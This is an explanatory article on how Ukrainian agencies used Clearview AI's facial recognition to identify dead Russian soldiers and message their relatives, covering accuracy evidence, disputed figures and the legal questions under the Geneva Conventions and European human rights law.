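# Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and Clearview AI: facial recognition in the war with Russia

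## How Ukraine obtained Clearview AI and how a face search works

In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian agencies began using software from the American company Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers. The software compares a photograph with billions of pictures that the company has copied from the web. Officials used the results to find the soldiers' relatives in Russia and write to them. The software was later used at checkpoints and by war crimes investigators. In the New York Times article *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (2022), Peter Singer, a security scholar at the think tank New America, said that Ukraine was the first major conflict to use facial recognition on such a scale.

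Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) dates from 2019. Its peacetime job was to move public services online, and its best-known product is Diia, an app that stores citizens' identity documents. Early in the war, the ministry said that it was considering offers of help from American AI companies. *Every photo in the World Wide Web is a clue* (2023), an interview with Clearview's chief executive by the state news agency Ukrinform, called Mintsyfra the company's main partner in the country. But the National Police and other bodies also had accounts, so a report that "Ukraine" used Clearview may refer to any of several agencies.

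On 23 March 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, a vice prime minister and the head of the Ministry of Digital Transformation, announced that Ukraine was using Clearview to identify Russian dead and contact their families. He described the software as one of many tools that Western businesses had given Ukraine for free, as Dave reported for Reuters in *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says*. Another was cloud storage from Amazon for the ministry's "critical data".

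Clearview AI is a New York company that Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded in 2017. It built its database by scraping (automatically copying) photographs from the web without the consent of the people in them. In March 2020 the database held 3 billion images from sites such as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, according to Fortune (2020), which also listed Walmart and the NBA among clients outside law enforcement. Privacy regulators in several countries had ruled against the company before the war, and it was still fighting a British fine in 2026 (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

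### The offer

Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said he got the idea from videos of captured Russian soldiers whom Russia dismissed as actors. He thought a face search could show who the men were. In early March he looked for a contact in the Ukrainian government. Lee Wolosky, a lawyer on the company's advisory board who had worked for the Biden administration, was already meeting Ukrainian officials and offered to deliver a letter.

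In the letter Ton-That proposed several uses: spotting spies and Russian operatives, countering false claims online, reuniting separated families and identifying the dead. On the dead he was bold. He wrote that the software could identify a body more easily than fingerprints could, and that it worked even on injured faces, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI makes face biometrics service available to Ukraine Ministry of Defense*, a trade-press summary of Reuters' first report. Wolosky added the vetting of people at checkpoints. (Ton-That's memory later shifted. In the 2023 interview he said that the company had not thought of identifying bodies until Ukraine had liberated some of its regions.)

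The letter led to a video call with Ukrainian officials in early March, when the company was offering free access. Reuters reported that the Defence Ministry began using the software on 12 March. The ministry declined to comment, and nobody outside it could yet say what it was using the software for. By early April Clearview had opened more than 200 accounts at five agencies and translated the app into Ukrainian.

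Ton-That described the conditions of free access in an interview for The Record's *At war with facial recognition*. Only government officials could have accounts. Clearview gave each agency a demonstration and then training, in which its staff ran photographs of unidentified people through the system and showed how to verify a result. Users had to confirm their device at login and enter a case number and a type of crime before each search. An administrator at each agency could audit searches and close accounts, and Clearview could cut off a whole agency, though it had never done so at the time of the interview. These details are the company's own account. The required entries suit criminal investigations, and Ton-That did not explain what an officer should enter when trying to identify a dead body.

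Clearview made no such offer to Russia. It told Reuters that nobody should rely on its results alone to identify someone, and that it expected users to comply with the Geneva Conventions.

### From photograph to name

A face search starts with a photograph, and the results depend heavily on its quality. The software then performs three operations, which engineers call detect, extract and match.

Detection means finding the face in the picture and drawing a box around it. If the program finds no face, the search normally ends there, but researchers can override this. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, an experiment from 2026, made the program process every image, even where detection had failed, despite the possible loss of accuracy.

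In extraction, a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. ArcFace, the open-source model in that experiment, typically produces 512 of them. No single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people until it produces similar lists for pictures of one person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

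To find a match, the program computes a similarity score between the new list and every list in the database, discards scores below a threshold, and ranks the rest. Comparing one face with a whole database is called one-to-many identification. It is much harder than what a phone does when it checks its owner's face against a single stored template.

Clearview then shows the user the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. The name comes from the linked page, perhaps a social media profile, rather than from the software, and someone has to decide whether the profile belongs to the person in the photograph. Ton-That gave a tattoo visible in both pictures as an example of a detail that confirms the match. Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat, who used a rival product, told The New York Times that it was "easy to misfire" but that experienced users had learned to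 corroborate what they found.

### Why Russian social media mattered

*Evolution of facial identification techniques*, a 2026 review, explains that the international police organisation INTERPOL recognises fingerprints, DNA and teeth as the primary methods of identifying the dead. Forensic services do not ordinarily use faces. Each primary method needs a record from the person's lifetime for comparison. Ukraine was unlikely to get such records for enemy soldiers, because they were in Russian clinics and army files or did not exist. But Russians had posted billions of photographs on VKontakte (VK), the country's largest social network, and Clearview said it had more than 2 billion images from there.

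This set Clearview apart from ordinary facial recognition software, which searches only the pictures its buyer loads. FindClone, which anyone could pay to use, also searched photographs scraped from VK, and Toler preferred it to Clearview. But FindClone was based in Russia, and sanctions were making it hard for foreigners to pay.

The size of Clearview's database is uncertain, and the published figures for early 2022 conflict. In mid-March 2022 the company's figure was 10 billion images. By 29 March it was 20 billion, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022), which reported the launch of a new version. The New York Times also gave 20 billion in April, but attributed it to Ton-That's letter, which he wrote when the company was still telling Reuters 10 billion. In April 2023 Ton-That gave a figure of more than 30 billion. The count reached 40 billion that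 November and 50 billion by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*.

A February 2026 contract with the US border agency covered more than 60 billion images, according to ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI*. The company profile in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* now advertises "70+ billion". Growth during the year could explain the difference.

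For identifying Russians, the number of images from Russian platforms matters more than the size of the whole database, and that number seems to have barely changed in the first year. In March 2022, Clearview claimed to have over 2 billion images from VK alone. In April 2023, when the database was three times as large, Ton-That said it had about 2 billion from all Russian platforms. These figures all come from the company. They count pictures, not people, and one active VK user might account for hundreds.

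### Chance matches

A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but also more likely to contain a stranger who looks similar. The expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the false match rate, which is the probability that the software wrongly judges pictures of two different people to show the same person.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any test of Clearview. If the software searches 2 billion images with a false match rate of one in a million, it will return about 2,000 chance matches. At a rate of one in a billion, it will return about two, and the probability of getting at least one is still around 86%. This calculation treats every image as an independent draw, which could bias the result in either direction. Several pictures of one lookalike will tend to match together, while young men of similar background with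 the same haircut resemble one another more than random pairs of people do.

A user can raise the threshold to remove chance matches, but this also removes some true ones. If the database has no picture of the dead man, every match is wrong, and the top one is only the stranger who looks most like him.

### The 99.85% claim

When Ukrinform asked whether the software had ever misidentified anyone, Ton-That answered that its accuracy "stands at 99.85%" and that it ranked first among Western products and second in the world. He didn't name a test, but the rankings suggest he was referring to the ongoing comparison of facial recognition algorithms run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. Clearview first entered that comparison in October 2021, for the easier task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The 99.85% most likely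 comes from NIST's search test, in which an algorithm has to find another photograph of a living person among some 12 million police mugshots.

If so, the score is good, but for a different task from identifying the dead, because the people in such photographs are alive and mostly facing the camera. In the same interview, Ton-That claimed 30 billion images, 2,500 times as many as the test contains. Most importantly, the hit rate covers only searches for people who are in the database, so a rate of 99.85% does not mean that a match to a corpse has a 0.15% chance of being wrong.

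### Recognising the dead

Richard Bassed, who heads forensic medicine at Monash University in Australia and was researching the technique, told Reuters in March 2022 that clouded eyes and injured, expressionless faces could make facial recognition unreliable on the dead. The US Armed Forces Medical Examiner System, which identifies US military dead, said it had not adopted automated facial recognition because the forensic community did not generally accept it.

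Reuters also mentioned research for the US Department of Energy that found decomposition made the technology less effective, and a 2021 conference paper with promising results. The first is probably Cornett, Bolme and colleagues' *Effects of Postmortem Decomposition on Face Recognition*, from the department's Oak Ridge laboratory. The study used 544 photographs of 42 people who had donated their bodies to the University of Tennessee's outdoor research site, where staff photographed each face daily as it decayed. Newer algorithms found faces reliably even in severe decomposition if the features were intact, but all of them failed on the most damaged faces.

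The test was easier than identifying the dead on a battlefield, because the researchers compared later pictures of a body with its earliest ones, also taken after death, while a Ukrainian officer had to match a corpse to a photo taken in life, such as a holiday snapshot. One algorithm also produced far more false matches than expected from its calibration on living faces. The wrongly paired faces tended to share discolouration and expression, which suggests that the software was treating signs of death as signs of identity. The researchers considered false accept rates of one in 100 to one in 1,000 the most relevant in practice. At a rate of one in 1,000, a search of 2 billion images would produce 2 million wrong matches.

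The conference paper is probably Donida Labati, De Angelis and colleagues' *Automatic face recognition for forensic identification of persons deceased in humanitarian emergencies* (2021). The Milan team tested software on migrants who had died in the Mediterranean, called the results "satisfactory", and recommended it as a support tool for forensic scientists. The best algorithm had an equal error rate of 13.21% on a set of 330 images of the dead. At that setting, it wrongly rejects about one in eight matching pairs and wrongly accepts about one in eight non-matching pairs. That may be accurate enough to help a pathologist with a short list of missing persons, but it is far too inaccurate for searching billions of strangers' faces.

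Michalski, Malec and colleagues, including Bassed, reported a far larger test in *Facial recognition for disaster victim identification* (2024). They tried to match 7,960 mortuary images against a database of several million portraits like those on passports and driving licences, using a commercial algorithm from Cognitec. The software could not extract a template from 76% of the images that showed a face, so those images were never searched. With front-on portraits the failure rate fell to 11%, though it was 19% for people who had died of trauma and 39% for those who had been burned.

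Among the portraits that yielded a template, the software ranked the right person first in 46% of searches and in the top 100 in 53%. At the same setting, it returned at least one false candidate in 40% of searches where the dead person was not in the database. For example, if 50 out of 100 dead men had a picture in the database, the software would rank the right man first for 23 of them. It would also return a stranger for 20 of the 50 who were missing from it, and the results screen would look much the same in either case.

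These numbers do not apply directly to Clearview, which uses its own algorithm. Clearview may hold many pictures of the same man from different angles, which should help it. But its database is thousands of times larger, and a soldier's phone picture of a body is seldom a front-on mortuary portrait. Nobody appears to have published a test of Clearview on the dead, so no public evidence supports Ton-That's assurance about injured faces.

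The human check at the end can also fail. In *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification*, a 2024 study of 29 cases, trained experts compared photos of dead migrants with photos taken while they were alive. Most of the dead had well-preserved faces. The experts were 85% accurate and twice excluded the right person.

More recent work has tried to repair the photograph before anyone compares it. *FlowID* (2026) describes a generative model that reconstructs damaged faces so that communities might recognise them. The paper warns that a reconstruction can mislead a family, and it leaves the final identification to forensic professionals.

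## Identifying dead Russian soldiers and contacting their families

Fedorov made his announcement of 23 March 2022 in a Facebook post and a Reuters interview, which differ in tone. He wrote in the post, quoted in translation in AFP's *Kyiv says using AI, social media to identify slain Russians* (2022), that Ukraine was using pictures of bodies to find dead soldiers' profiles on social networks and report the deaths to friends and relatives. His stated aim was to dispel the "myth" that no conscripts take part and nobody dies in the invasion, which Moscow calls a special military operation. He added that Ukraine was setting up an automatic system to call people in Russia and tell them the truth about "the Russian murderers in our house".

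Neither AFP nor the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi mentioned Clearview in reporting the post. Militarnyi's *Artificial intelligence will help inform relatives of the deceased russians in Ukraine* credited the face recognition that the ministry used for signing documents in Diia, and added that a customer-service system intended for Diia users would place the calls. Diia's software could perhaps compare two pictures, but it would not have included billions of photographs of Russians. Fedorov told Reuters that Clearview was the tool for finding soldiers' accounts. It is unclear whether the calls ever began. When Fedorov described the procedure on American television in May, he mentioned only messages.

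He was gentler with Reuters, calling the messages "a courtesy to the mothers of those soldiers", who would learn that they had lost their sons and could come for the bodies, as Dave reported. He declined to say how many bodies the software had identified. He also said that Ukraine was not using it on its own dead, but gave no reason. According to The Record, investigators were later identifying the dead of both sides. Melvin (2022) reported in *Complex Questions as Face Recognition Tech Joins Ukraine War* that AFP asked the Ukrainian authorities for more detail and got no reply.

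A Kremlin spokesperson told Reuters that Moscow knew nothing about Ukraine using facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, and that there were "too many fakes coming out of Ukraine". The spokesperson referred questions about recovering bodies to the Defence Ministry, which did not immediately respond. Russia's official death toll, by then three weeks old, was 498, while Ukraine's military claimed about 15,000 Russian soldiers had died.

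### From a body to a message

Ton-That gave the clearest description of a single search in an interview with the US broadcaster Voice of America (Taboh, 2022, *Scanning the Corpse's Face*). Ukrainian officials had photographs of two dead soldiers, only one of whom carried identification. They ran the other man's face through Clearview and found his social media profile. *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, which Bergengruen wrote for TIME in November 2023, may recount the same episode. In that version, Ton-That was training 85 members of the National Police over video when one shared his screen to show that he had already identified two dead Russians. Ton-That is the source for both stories, and in neither did he say how the police confirmed the identification or whether anyone wrote to the family.

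Leonid Tymchenko, who ran the police's information and analysis department, told Voice of America in June 2022 that the software "works perfect" and that more than five police departments used it. Later, as deputy interior minister, he told TIME that it had often identified men from grainy pictures in which their eyes were closed or their faces partly burned.

Mintsyfra identified some of the dead itself and also contacted relatives. CNN (2022) filmed Russian bodies stacked in a refrigerated train car and then asked the ministry how it identified them. Staff used several techniques, and face search was the most effective. After a match, they messaged the man's friends and relatives. CNN reporter Sara Sidner asked Fedorov why the ministry sent families often gruesome pictures of the dead. He explained the purpose and did not dispute that the ministry sent them.

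Most reports say that the IT Army, volunteer hackers who take direction from the Ukrainian government, sent the photographs of dead Russian soldiers to their friends and relatives. Quay's *Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian soldiers* describes a video in which the group explains its method. Someone photographs a body. Software searches for the man's online accounts and uses pictures of him with friends and relatives to find theirs. The volunteers then tell one of these people about the death and attach the photograph. In the video, a distorted voice accuses the Russian army of leaving its dead to rot and says that Russian mothers stopped the first Chechen war.

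The program in the video resembled Clearview. Ton-That told The Record that the company had not given the IT Army any accounts, and that he had no information suggesting the volunteers were running Clearview searches. He thought someone might have shared a screenshot. He had asked officials whether this was their way of notifying families, and they assured him it was not their official procedure. He said all Clearview's users had a policy of telling relatives "in a humane way". That is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's answer to CNN. Perhaps the ministry and the police worked differently, or the officials did not consider the photographs inhumane.

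*Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers' Families Get Answers From the Enemy* (Latypova, 2022), an article in The Moscow Times, describes how a Ukraine-based journalist tried to contact the family of Artysh Namchal, a soldier from Abakan in Siberia. The journalist approached Vasiliy Matenov, a Russian blogger popular with ethnic minorities, who found the relatives and passed on the journalist's details. Namchal was then a prisoner, according to Matenov, and his relatives apparently chose not to respond.

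A month later a photograph of what seemed to be his body spread online. Ukrainian accounts posted news of his death on the VK page of the recording studio he owned, and one commented that he should have gone on living instead of going to Ukraine to kill. Others wrote to people on his friends list. One called its work a "family-finding mission" and attached the photograph. The Moscow Times could not establish whether he was alive, and Russia's Defence Ministry had not confirmed his death. Latypova did not report that anyone had used a face search in this case, but it shows what a message to "friends and relatives" could look like.

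### Other ways to reach relatives

Ukraine began publishing pictures of dead Russian soldiers before it had Clearview. On 27 February 2022 the Interior Ministry announced Look for Your Own, a website and Telegram channel that posted images and documents of captured and killed soldiers and invited relatives to come forward. The project didn't need facial recognition software because families identified the soldiers. Viktor Andrusiv, the ministry adviser who coordinated it, said in early March that the channel had 700,000 subscribers, 90% of them in Russia, and that its purpose was exclusively humanitarian. Russia blocked the website, but the Telegram channel kept operating.

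The government also ran a hotline for soldiers' relatives, "Come Back Alive from Ukraine", and an online form for claiming a body. Fedorov did not tell Reuters how the bodies would get home, and Reuters could not find out. Alongside these official services, Ukrainians ran Telegram channels such as Cargo 200, which was named after the Soviet military code for returning corpses and posted pictures of prisoners and the dead.

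Later the Interior Ministry set up Poter.net (Russian for "no losses"), a searchable database of dead soldiers whom Clearview helped to identify, with links to information from Russian social media. Relatives have to look up a name themselves, so nobody receives an unexpected picture of a corpse. Bergengruen reported that the site listed more than 71,000 people on 13 November 2023, but did not say how many had been identified by face search alone.

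That is a large number for a list of names. A team from the news site Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and volunteers also confirms deaths by name, and it reached 100,001 only in March 2025, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported. The larger number is still possible, since Mediazona and another Russian outlet, Meduza, used excess deaths among men to estimate that 160,000 Russian soldiers died in the first three years of the war.

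### What the figures count

By mid-April 2022, officials had run more than 8,600 Clearview searches since the invasion, and the IT Army had notified 582 families, according to the summary in Fox LA's *Ukraine using facial recognition to identify dead Russians, contact families* (2022). Both figures appear in most accounts of the practice and come from a Washington Post report of 15 April. The search total covers about 50 days of war, but the Defence Ministry began using the software only on 12 March, so nearly all the searches probably took place within five weeks, at around 250 a day.

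Not every search identified a dead soldier. An officer may try several pictures of the same man, a search may return nothing or a stranger, and some of the faces belonged to prisoners. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022) nonetheless described the searches as scans of more than 8,600 soldiers "killed in the invasion". Tymchenko also seems to have overstated the results of the early months. He told TIME that "every day we identified hundreds of Russians", living and dead, but at 250 searches a day, almost every search would have had to succeed. He may have been thinking of a later and busier period.

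In the video appealing to Russian mothers, the IT Army said it had identified 582 bodies and informed their relatives.

In mid-May, CNN reported a third figure from Mintsyfra, which said it had identified "about 300 cases". This figure is later than the IT Army's 582 but only about half as large, so it cannot include all of the IT Army's cases. The ministry may have counted only its own work or applied a stricter standard of proof, or the volunteers may have exaggerated. Neither body has publicly reconciled the two numbers.

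The two counts add up to fewer than 900, even if no soldier appears in both. The military analyst Michael Kofman put Russian deaths at about 10,000 by June 2022, and Ukraine claimed almost 27,000 by mid-May. Even on Kofman's lower estimate, direct messages based on these identifications reached the families of fewer than one in ten of the dead that spring.

### The ministry's defence

Fedorov defended the messages as a kindness to mothers, a way for families to recover bodies, and an answer to Russian propaganda. He put courtesy first in the Reuters interview in March, but by May he told CNN that the first of two goals was to show Russians that there was a real war in which their soldiers were dying and were weaker than they looked on television. The second was for families to collect the bodies. The ministry gave The Record the same two reasons. *Photos of the Dead* (2022), from the Lieber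 Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, noted that Ukrainian officials considered the notifications necessary.

There is good evidence that families needed information. By early June 2022, Russia had not updated its death toll since 25 March. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *‘My sister and I went through all the morgues’* (2023) examined 10,000 social media posts about people missing in the war and found mentions of 1,365 Russian soldiers. While the Defence Ministry kept quiet, the soldiers' relatives were calling military units, hospitals and morgues themselves, sometimes for months or years. Without a body, they could not hold a burial or receive compensation. According to Latypova, hundreds of families had learned of a death from Ukrainian posts by June 2022. One family saw a photograph from Bucha of a dead man who looked like their relative, hoped it was fake, and later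 had to accept that it was real.

A message from Ukraine could end a family's uncertainty, but it did not bring the body home or require the Russian army to confirm the death. The ministry suggested that relatives travel to Ukraine to collect the body, but neither Reuters nor CNN described a family that had done so.

In March Fedorov said that families had claimed a "high" percentage of the soldiers identified, which Reuters could not confirm. In May he told CNN that 80% of the replies were hostile. People wrote that they would come to Ukraine and kill the senders, or that Ukrainians deserved what was happening to them. In the other 20%, some people were grateful and some wanted to collect the body.

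These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. The ministry wrote to friends as well as relatives, so several people could have replied about each dead soldier. If five people replied about each one, and four sent threats while the fifth asked for the body, 80% of the replies would be hostile and every soldier would still be claimed. It is impossible to tell whether anything like this happened, because Fedorov gave Reuters no number of bodies and CNN no number of replies.

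The replies are also a poor sample of opinion. Matenov said that some families feared trouble with the Russian authorities if they had contact with Ukrainians, and that the military told others to do nothing. Fedorov's percentages would therefore count relatives who replied in anger but not those who believed the message and were afraid to answer.

Still, 80% is a poor result for the goal that Fedorov put first. The replies he quoted came from people who had learned that Russians were dying and supported the war anyway, or supported it more. The IT Army's use of the first Chechen war as a precedent has the same weakness, because that war was "hugely unpopular" in Russia, as Quay noted, so the mothers who protested had much of the public with them.

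Any effect of the messages on Russian public opinion would be very hard to detect. A few hundred messages are a tiny part of what a country of more than 140 million people hears about a war, and local Russian media were reporting soldiers' funerals anyway. By March 2025 anyone could look up the names of 100,001 soldiers confirmed dead, and the Kremlin's story of a war without deaths had failed, but Russia was still fighting.

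### Objections to the practice

Critics objected most strongly to the pictures. Perala (2022) reported that one researcher called the IT Army's notifications "psychological warfare". Fedorov would probably not have denied this, since he said openly that he wanted to change what Russians believed. In his favour, when the identifications were correct, the messages gave families true information that their own government was withholding. But the IT Army could have told them without sending a photograph of a corpse. Sarah Ashbridge, a specialist in recovering dead soldiers at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told The Moscow Times that ordinary people should not see pictures of decomposition, least of all as the first news of a relative's death.

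The best argument for sending a photograph is that relatives would not believe the message without it. The Kremlin was already dismissing Ukrainian claims as fakes, and a stranger's message saying, without proof, that a son is dead looks like a cruel trick. That argument supports offering a picture to relatives who ask for proof, but not attaching one to the first message, let alone sending it to the dead man's friends on social media. Lawyers at IFHV, a German institute for humanitarian law, also doubted that a warring party should contact relatives directly.

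According to IAPP's summary of the Washington Post report, military analysts worried that the messages could harden families' support for the war. Fedorov's 80% figure is consistent with that concern but doesn't prove it, because many of the angry relatives may have supported the war before they received the message, and nobody asked them. Both the analysts' prediction and the ministry's hope depend on how people's views changed, which a single reply cannot show.

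Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, objected to Clearview's use of photographs that people had put online for quite different purposes. She told Voice of America that the company had turned them into "a weapon that's now being used in a theater of war". Ton-That usually answers that Clearview searches public information, much as Google does. Many readers will find that sufficient for a soldier who posted his own portrait and then invaded another country. It is a weaker answer for the friend next to him in a holiday picture, whom the IT Army's method was designed to find.

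Ukraine's practice could also set a precedent for Russia to identify dead Ukrainian soldiers, perhaps with a service such as FindClone, and message their mothers. Those who defend the practice can answer that Ukraine's case was special because the Russian state was hiding its dead from their families. That is a real difference, but each government would judge for itself whether its enemy was hiding enough deaths to justify the messages.

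Finally, the message might go to the wrong family. Melvin reported that Jim Hendler, who directs a data institute at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, raised the possibility that a parent could be told a living child is dead. Ashbridge expected a "significant percentage" of identifications to be wrong because bodies decompose in different ways, and expected more errors as summer heat sped up decay. Neither cited an actual case. Clearview responds that a match is only a lead for a trained investigator to check. Relatives can also see from the photograph if the man is a stranger, though a badly damaged face may mislead them too.

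Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that after most wars many families never find out what happened to a missing soldier, and that a tool that left fewer families in that position would do some good. He doubted, however, that face recognition was the right tool.

Latypova found a mother who went through a false alarm, though no software was involved. A Ukrainian woman found the son's phone book in a town that Russian troops had just left, called the mother, and promised to bury him properly if his body turned up. The family feared for several days that he was dead, but he was alive and had dropped the book during the retreat. The mother did not blame the caller. She said her family had opposed the war from the start and that the experience had only deepened their hatred of the Russian government.

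## What the law says about identifying the dead and informing relatives

Identifying a dead soldier, telling his family, and sending them a photograph of the corpse raise different legal questions, though public debate about Ukraine's practice often treated them as one act. Identification is the easiest to defend, because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires it. Lawyers disagree about direct messages to families, and sending the photographs is the hardest to justify.

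### Identifying the body

Article 16 of the First Geneva Convention requires a warring party to record, for each dead enemy soldier who falls into its hands, "any particulars which may assist in his identification". The examples listed include name, date of birth and rank. Graf and Neumann (2022), of the Bochum institute IFHV, argued that face search is allowed because the list is open. The convention's drafters could not have included a technology that did not exist in 1949, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the list illustrative in its commentary.

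The rules on prisoners support this reading. When a prisoner cannot say who he is, the Third Geneva Convention requires his captors to use "all possible means" to find out. In its *Note on the National Information Bureau* (2025), the ICRC's legal division accepts fingerprints and retinal scans for this purpose.

Graf and Neumann also cited Article 33 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, as imposing a duty to search for, identify and recover the dead. But the text, reproduced in Every Casualty Counts' *Geneva Conventions provisions for missing persons and remains*, only requires the parties to "endeavour to agree on arrangements for teams" to do this work. The argument therefore depends mainly on Article 16 and on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

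Graf and Neumann thought one could argue that a party to a conflict, such as Ukraine, has a duty to use face search where the technology is available. The ICRC's *Humanity after life* (2025) describes identification as an "obligation of means", so a party must do all it can with the means it has. But face search often returns photos of strangers, so it adds little unless someone checks the results. Graf and Neumann recommended it only as an additional tool.

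They also argued that data protection law should not block identification. According to the ICRC's commentary, states that adopt such laws must make sure they can still comply with Article 16. This answers an objection to the ministry keeping a file on a dead soldier. But it does not settle whether Clearview could lawfully copy the photographs, because a duty to identify the dead does not require using a particular company's database. The ICRC's legal division still expects the offices that handle such files to follow the data protection rules that apply to them, including collecting no more data than they need.

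Grote (2025), in *Data and the dead*, pointed out how much freedom Article 16 leaves in recording details about dead soldiers. It allows anything that "may assist" identification, whereas the Fourth Geneva Convention limits the record for civilians who die in internment to what is "necessary". Even this broad wording is a poor basis for the IT Army's next step, searching for the accounts of the dead man's friends and relatives. A picture of him with his mother might help to confirm his name, but the Convention's procedure for soldiers doesn't require her account, because the soldier's own state is supposed to inform her.

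### Telling the family

The authorities holding a dead soldier's body send its details to their country's National Information Bureau, an office that every party to an international war must set up. The bureau passes them to the Central Tracing Agency, a branch of the ICRC, which forwards them to the soldier's state. That state then tells the family. The soldier's valuables and half of his identity disc also go through the bureau.

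The parties must also prepare death certificates or authenticated lists of the dead. A face match can therefore be recorded as a lead. But someone has to confirm the identity before the name goes on a list, and messaging relatives straight after a search skips that step.

Graf and Neumann found nothing in the Conventions, the commentaries or state practice about a warring party contacting enemy families directly. They concluded that Ukraine's messages contradicted the system, which is meant to give families accurate information without causing needless pain. William Biggerstaff, a military law professor at the US Naval War College, was more cautious in his article for the Lieber Institute. He found no breach of customary law, which sets no procedure for notifying families, but called bypassing the Agency "arguably a technical violation" of Article 16.

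Contacting relatives directly is probably lawful in addition to the official procedure, but not in place of it. Article 16 requires a party to forward information to the bureau but does not forbid it to tell anyone else, so the text does not clearly support an outright ban. As Grote noted, customary law requires parties to give families any information they have about missing relatives. It does not specify how. Relatives can also send an enquiry to the enemy's bureau, which normally has to answer.

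On that reading, Ukraine's compliance depends on whether it also sent the names to the Agency. Biggerstaff relied on reports that Ukraine was contacting families without involving the Agency. But neither he nor Graf and Neumann examined what Ukraine's bureau forwarded, or what Russia's bureau did with the names it received. Without that information, nobody can say whether Ukraine breached Article 16.

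Ukraine's defenders reply that the official route was useless because Russia was hiding its losses. Biggerstaff took this seriously and thought it hard to show that Ukraine was acting in bad faith. The ICRC's commentary allows the Agency to suspend transmission if a state repeatedly misuses the information for propaganda, but he acknowledged that this decision belongs to the Agency, not the state holding the bodies. The Agency can also inform a family directly if it believes this will harm nobody. Ukraine could therefore have asked it to bypass Moscow, though the Agency might have refused or failed to reach the families.

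Concealment also varied from family to family. The Moscow Times (2022) cited local media reports from March 2022 that officials had given some bereaved families a rough location. The argument is strong for relatives whom the Russian army had told nothing, but a Ukrainian official writing to a stranger on VK could seldom know whether that person was one of them.

The official procedure also gives relatives protection that a direct message does not. The Agency considers whether passing on information could harm the soldier's family, and the ICRC's rules require it to assess the risks to personal data. In Russia, where some families feared trouble with the authorities over contact with Ukrainians, an unexpected message could put the recipient at risk.

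### Photographs and the dignity of the dead

The Geneva Conventions prohibit robbing, mutilating and ill-treating the dead. Photographing a dead person's face to identify them does none of these things. The dispute is over what the photographer or their government may do with the picture afterwards.

Critics of Ukraine often cited Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity". Biggerstaff answered that the article does not cover a soldier who dies in battle, because he was never a prisoner. He also argued that the law punishes severe mistreatment of a body, not pictures of it. As an example, he noted that the US government released photographs of Saddam Hussein's dead sons in 2003 to convince Iraqis that the two had been killed.

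He may be right about Article 13, but other rules support the opposite conclusion. Article 34 of Additional Protocol I requires respect for the remains of the dead, which, according to the ICRC's commentary, includes shielding them from public curiosity. Grote also cited the commentary on the First Geneva Convention, which opposes making photographs of the dead public. These commentaries are influential but do not bind states.

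Because the word "public" is in the rule, it fits a Telegram channel with hundreds of thousands of subscribers, or a post on a dead man's VK page, much better than a private message to his mother. A message to several of his friends falls somewhere in between.

Criminal liability is less likely. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes "outrages upon personal dignity" a war crime, even if the victim is dead. *Visual representation of armed conflict-related deaths* (Santini, 2025) described convictions in Germany, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands for taking or sharing pictures of the war dead. Most of the defendants had posed with mutilated bodies or mocked them, for example by smiling and making a victory sign. Santini thought merely publishing a picture was unlikely to be an international crime. A taunting caption would strengthen a prosecutor's case.

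### What relatives could claim

Under human rights law, relatives can make a different argument, based on the harm to them rather than to the dead man. Graf and Neumann considered two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to people who saw a relative die or had to face the mutilated body. But Graf and Neumann found that the court had done so only where people witnessed a death that itself amounted to torture, and concluded that a photograph probably falls below this threshold. Other bodies may be more receptive, since according to Santini, the UN Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have treated disrespect for a corpse as ill-treatment of the family.

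Article 8, which protects private and family life, has a lower threshold and covers psychological integrity. Graf and Neumann argued that sending relatives a picture of a mutilated corpse for information warfare causes enough psychological harm to violate Article 8, and that face search adds the risk of distressing the wrong family. They acknowledged that the Court had never decided a sufficiently similar case.

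The closest precedent may be a case Santini discussed, in which a magazine published a photograph of a murdered French prefect. The Court gave weight to the violence of his death and to his family's trauma, which the magazine's wide circulation had made worse. The case supports the idea that a picture of a body can harm the living. But much of the harm there came from publication, and a Ukrainian message might reach only one person. The Ukrainian senders did, however, choose the relatives as their audience, while the magazine was addressing its readers.

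*Facial Recognition Technologies and Ukraine* (Liudva, 2023) explained that a state can justify interfering with private life if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The Court usually accepts national security as an aim, but Ukraine would have difficulty meeting the other two conditions. Graf and Neumann found no basis for the photographs in Ukrainian or international law, and Liudva wrote that Ukraine was using facial recognition without a legal framework. The photographs also fail the necessity condition if offering them on request would have worked as well. The case against sending only a written message would be much weaker.

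### Whether a court could hold Ukraine responsible

No court or official body appears to have ruled on the messages. A claim over them could fail on jurisdiction, which Graf and Neumann explicitly set aside. It could also fail if the IT Army's conduct does not count as Ukraine's, or if Ukraine's wartime derogation covers that conduct, and they did not examine either question.

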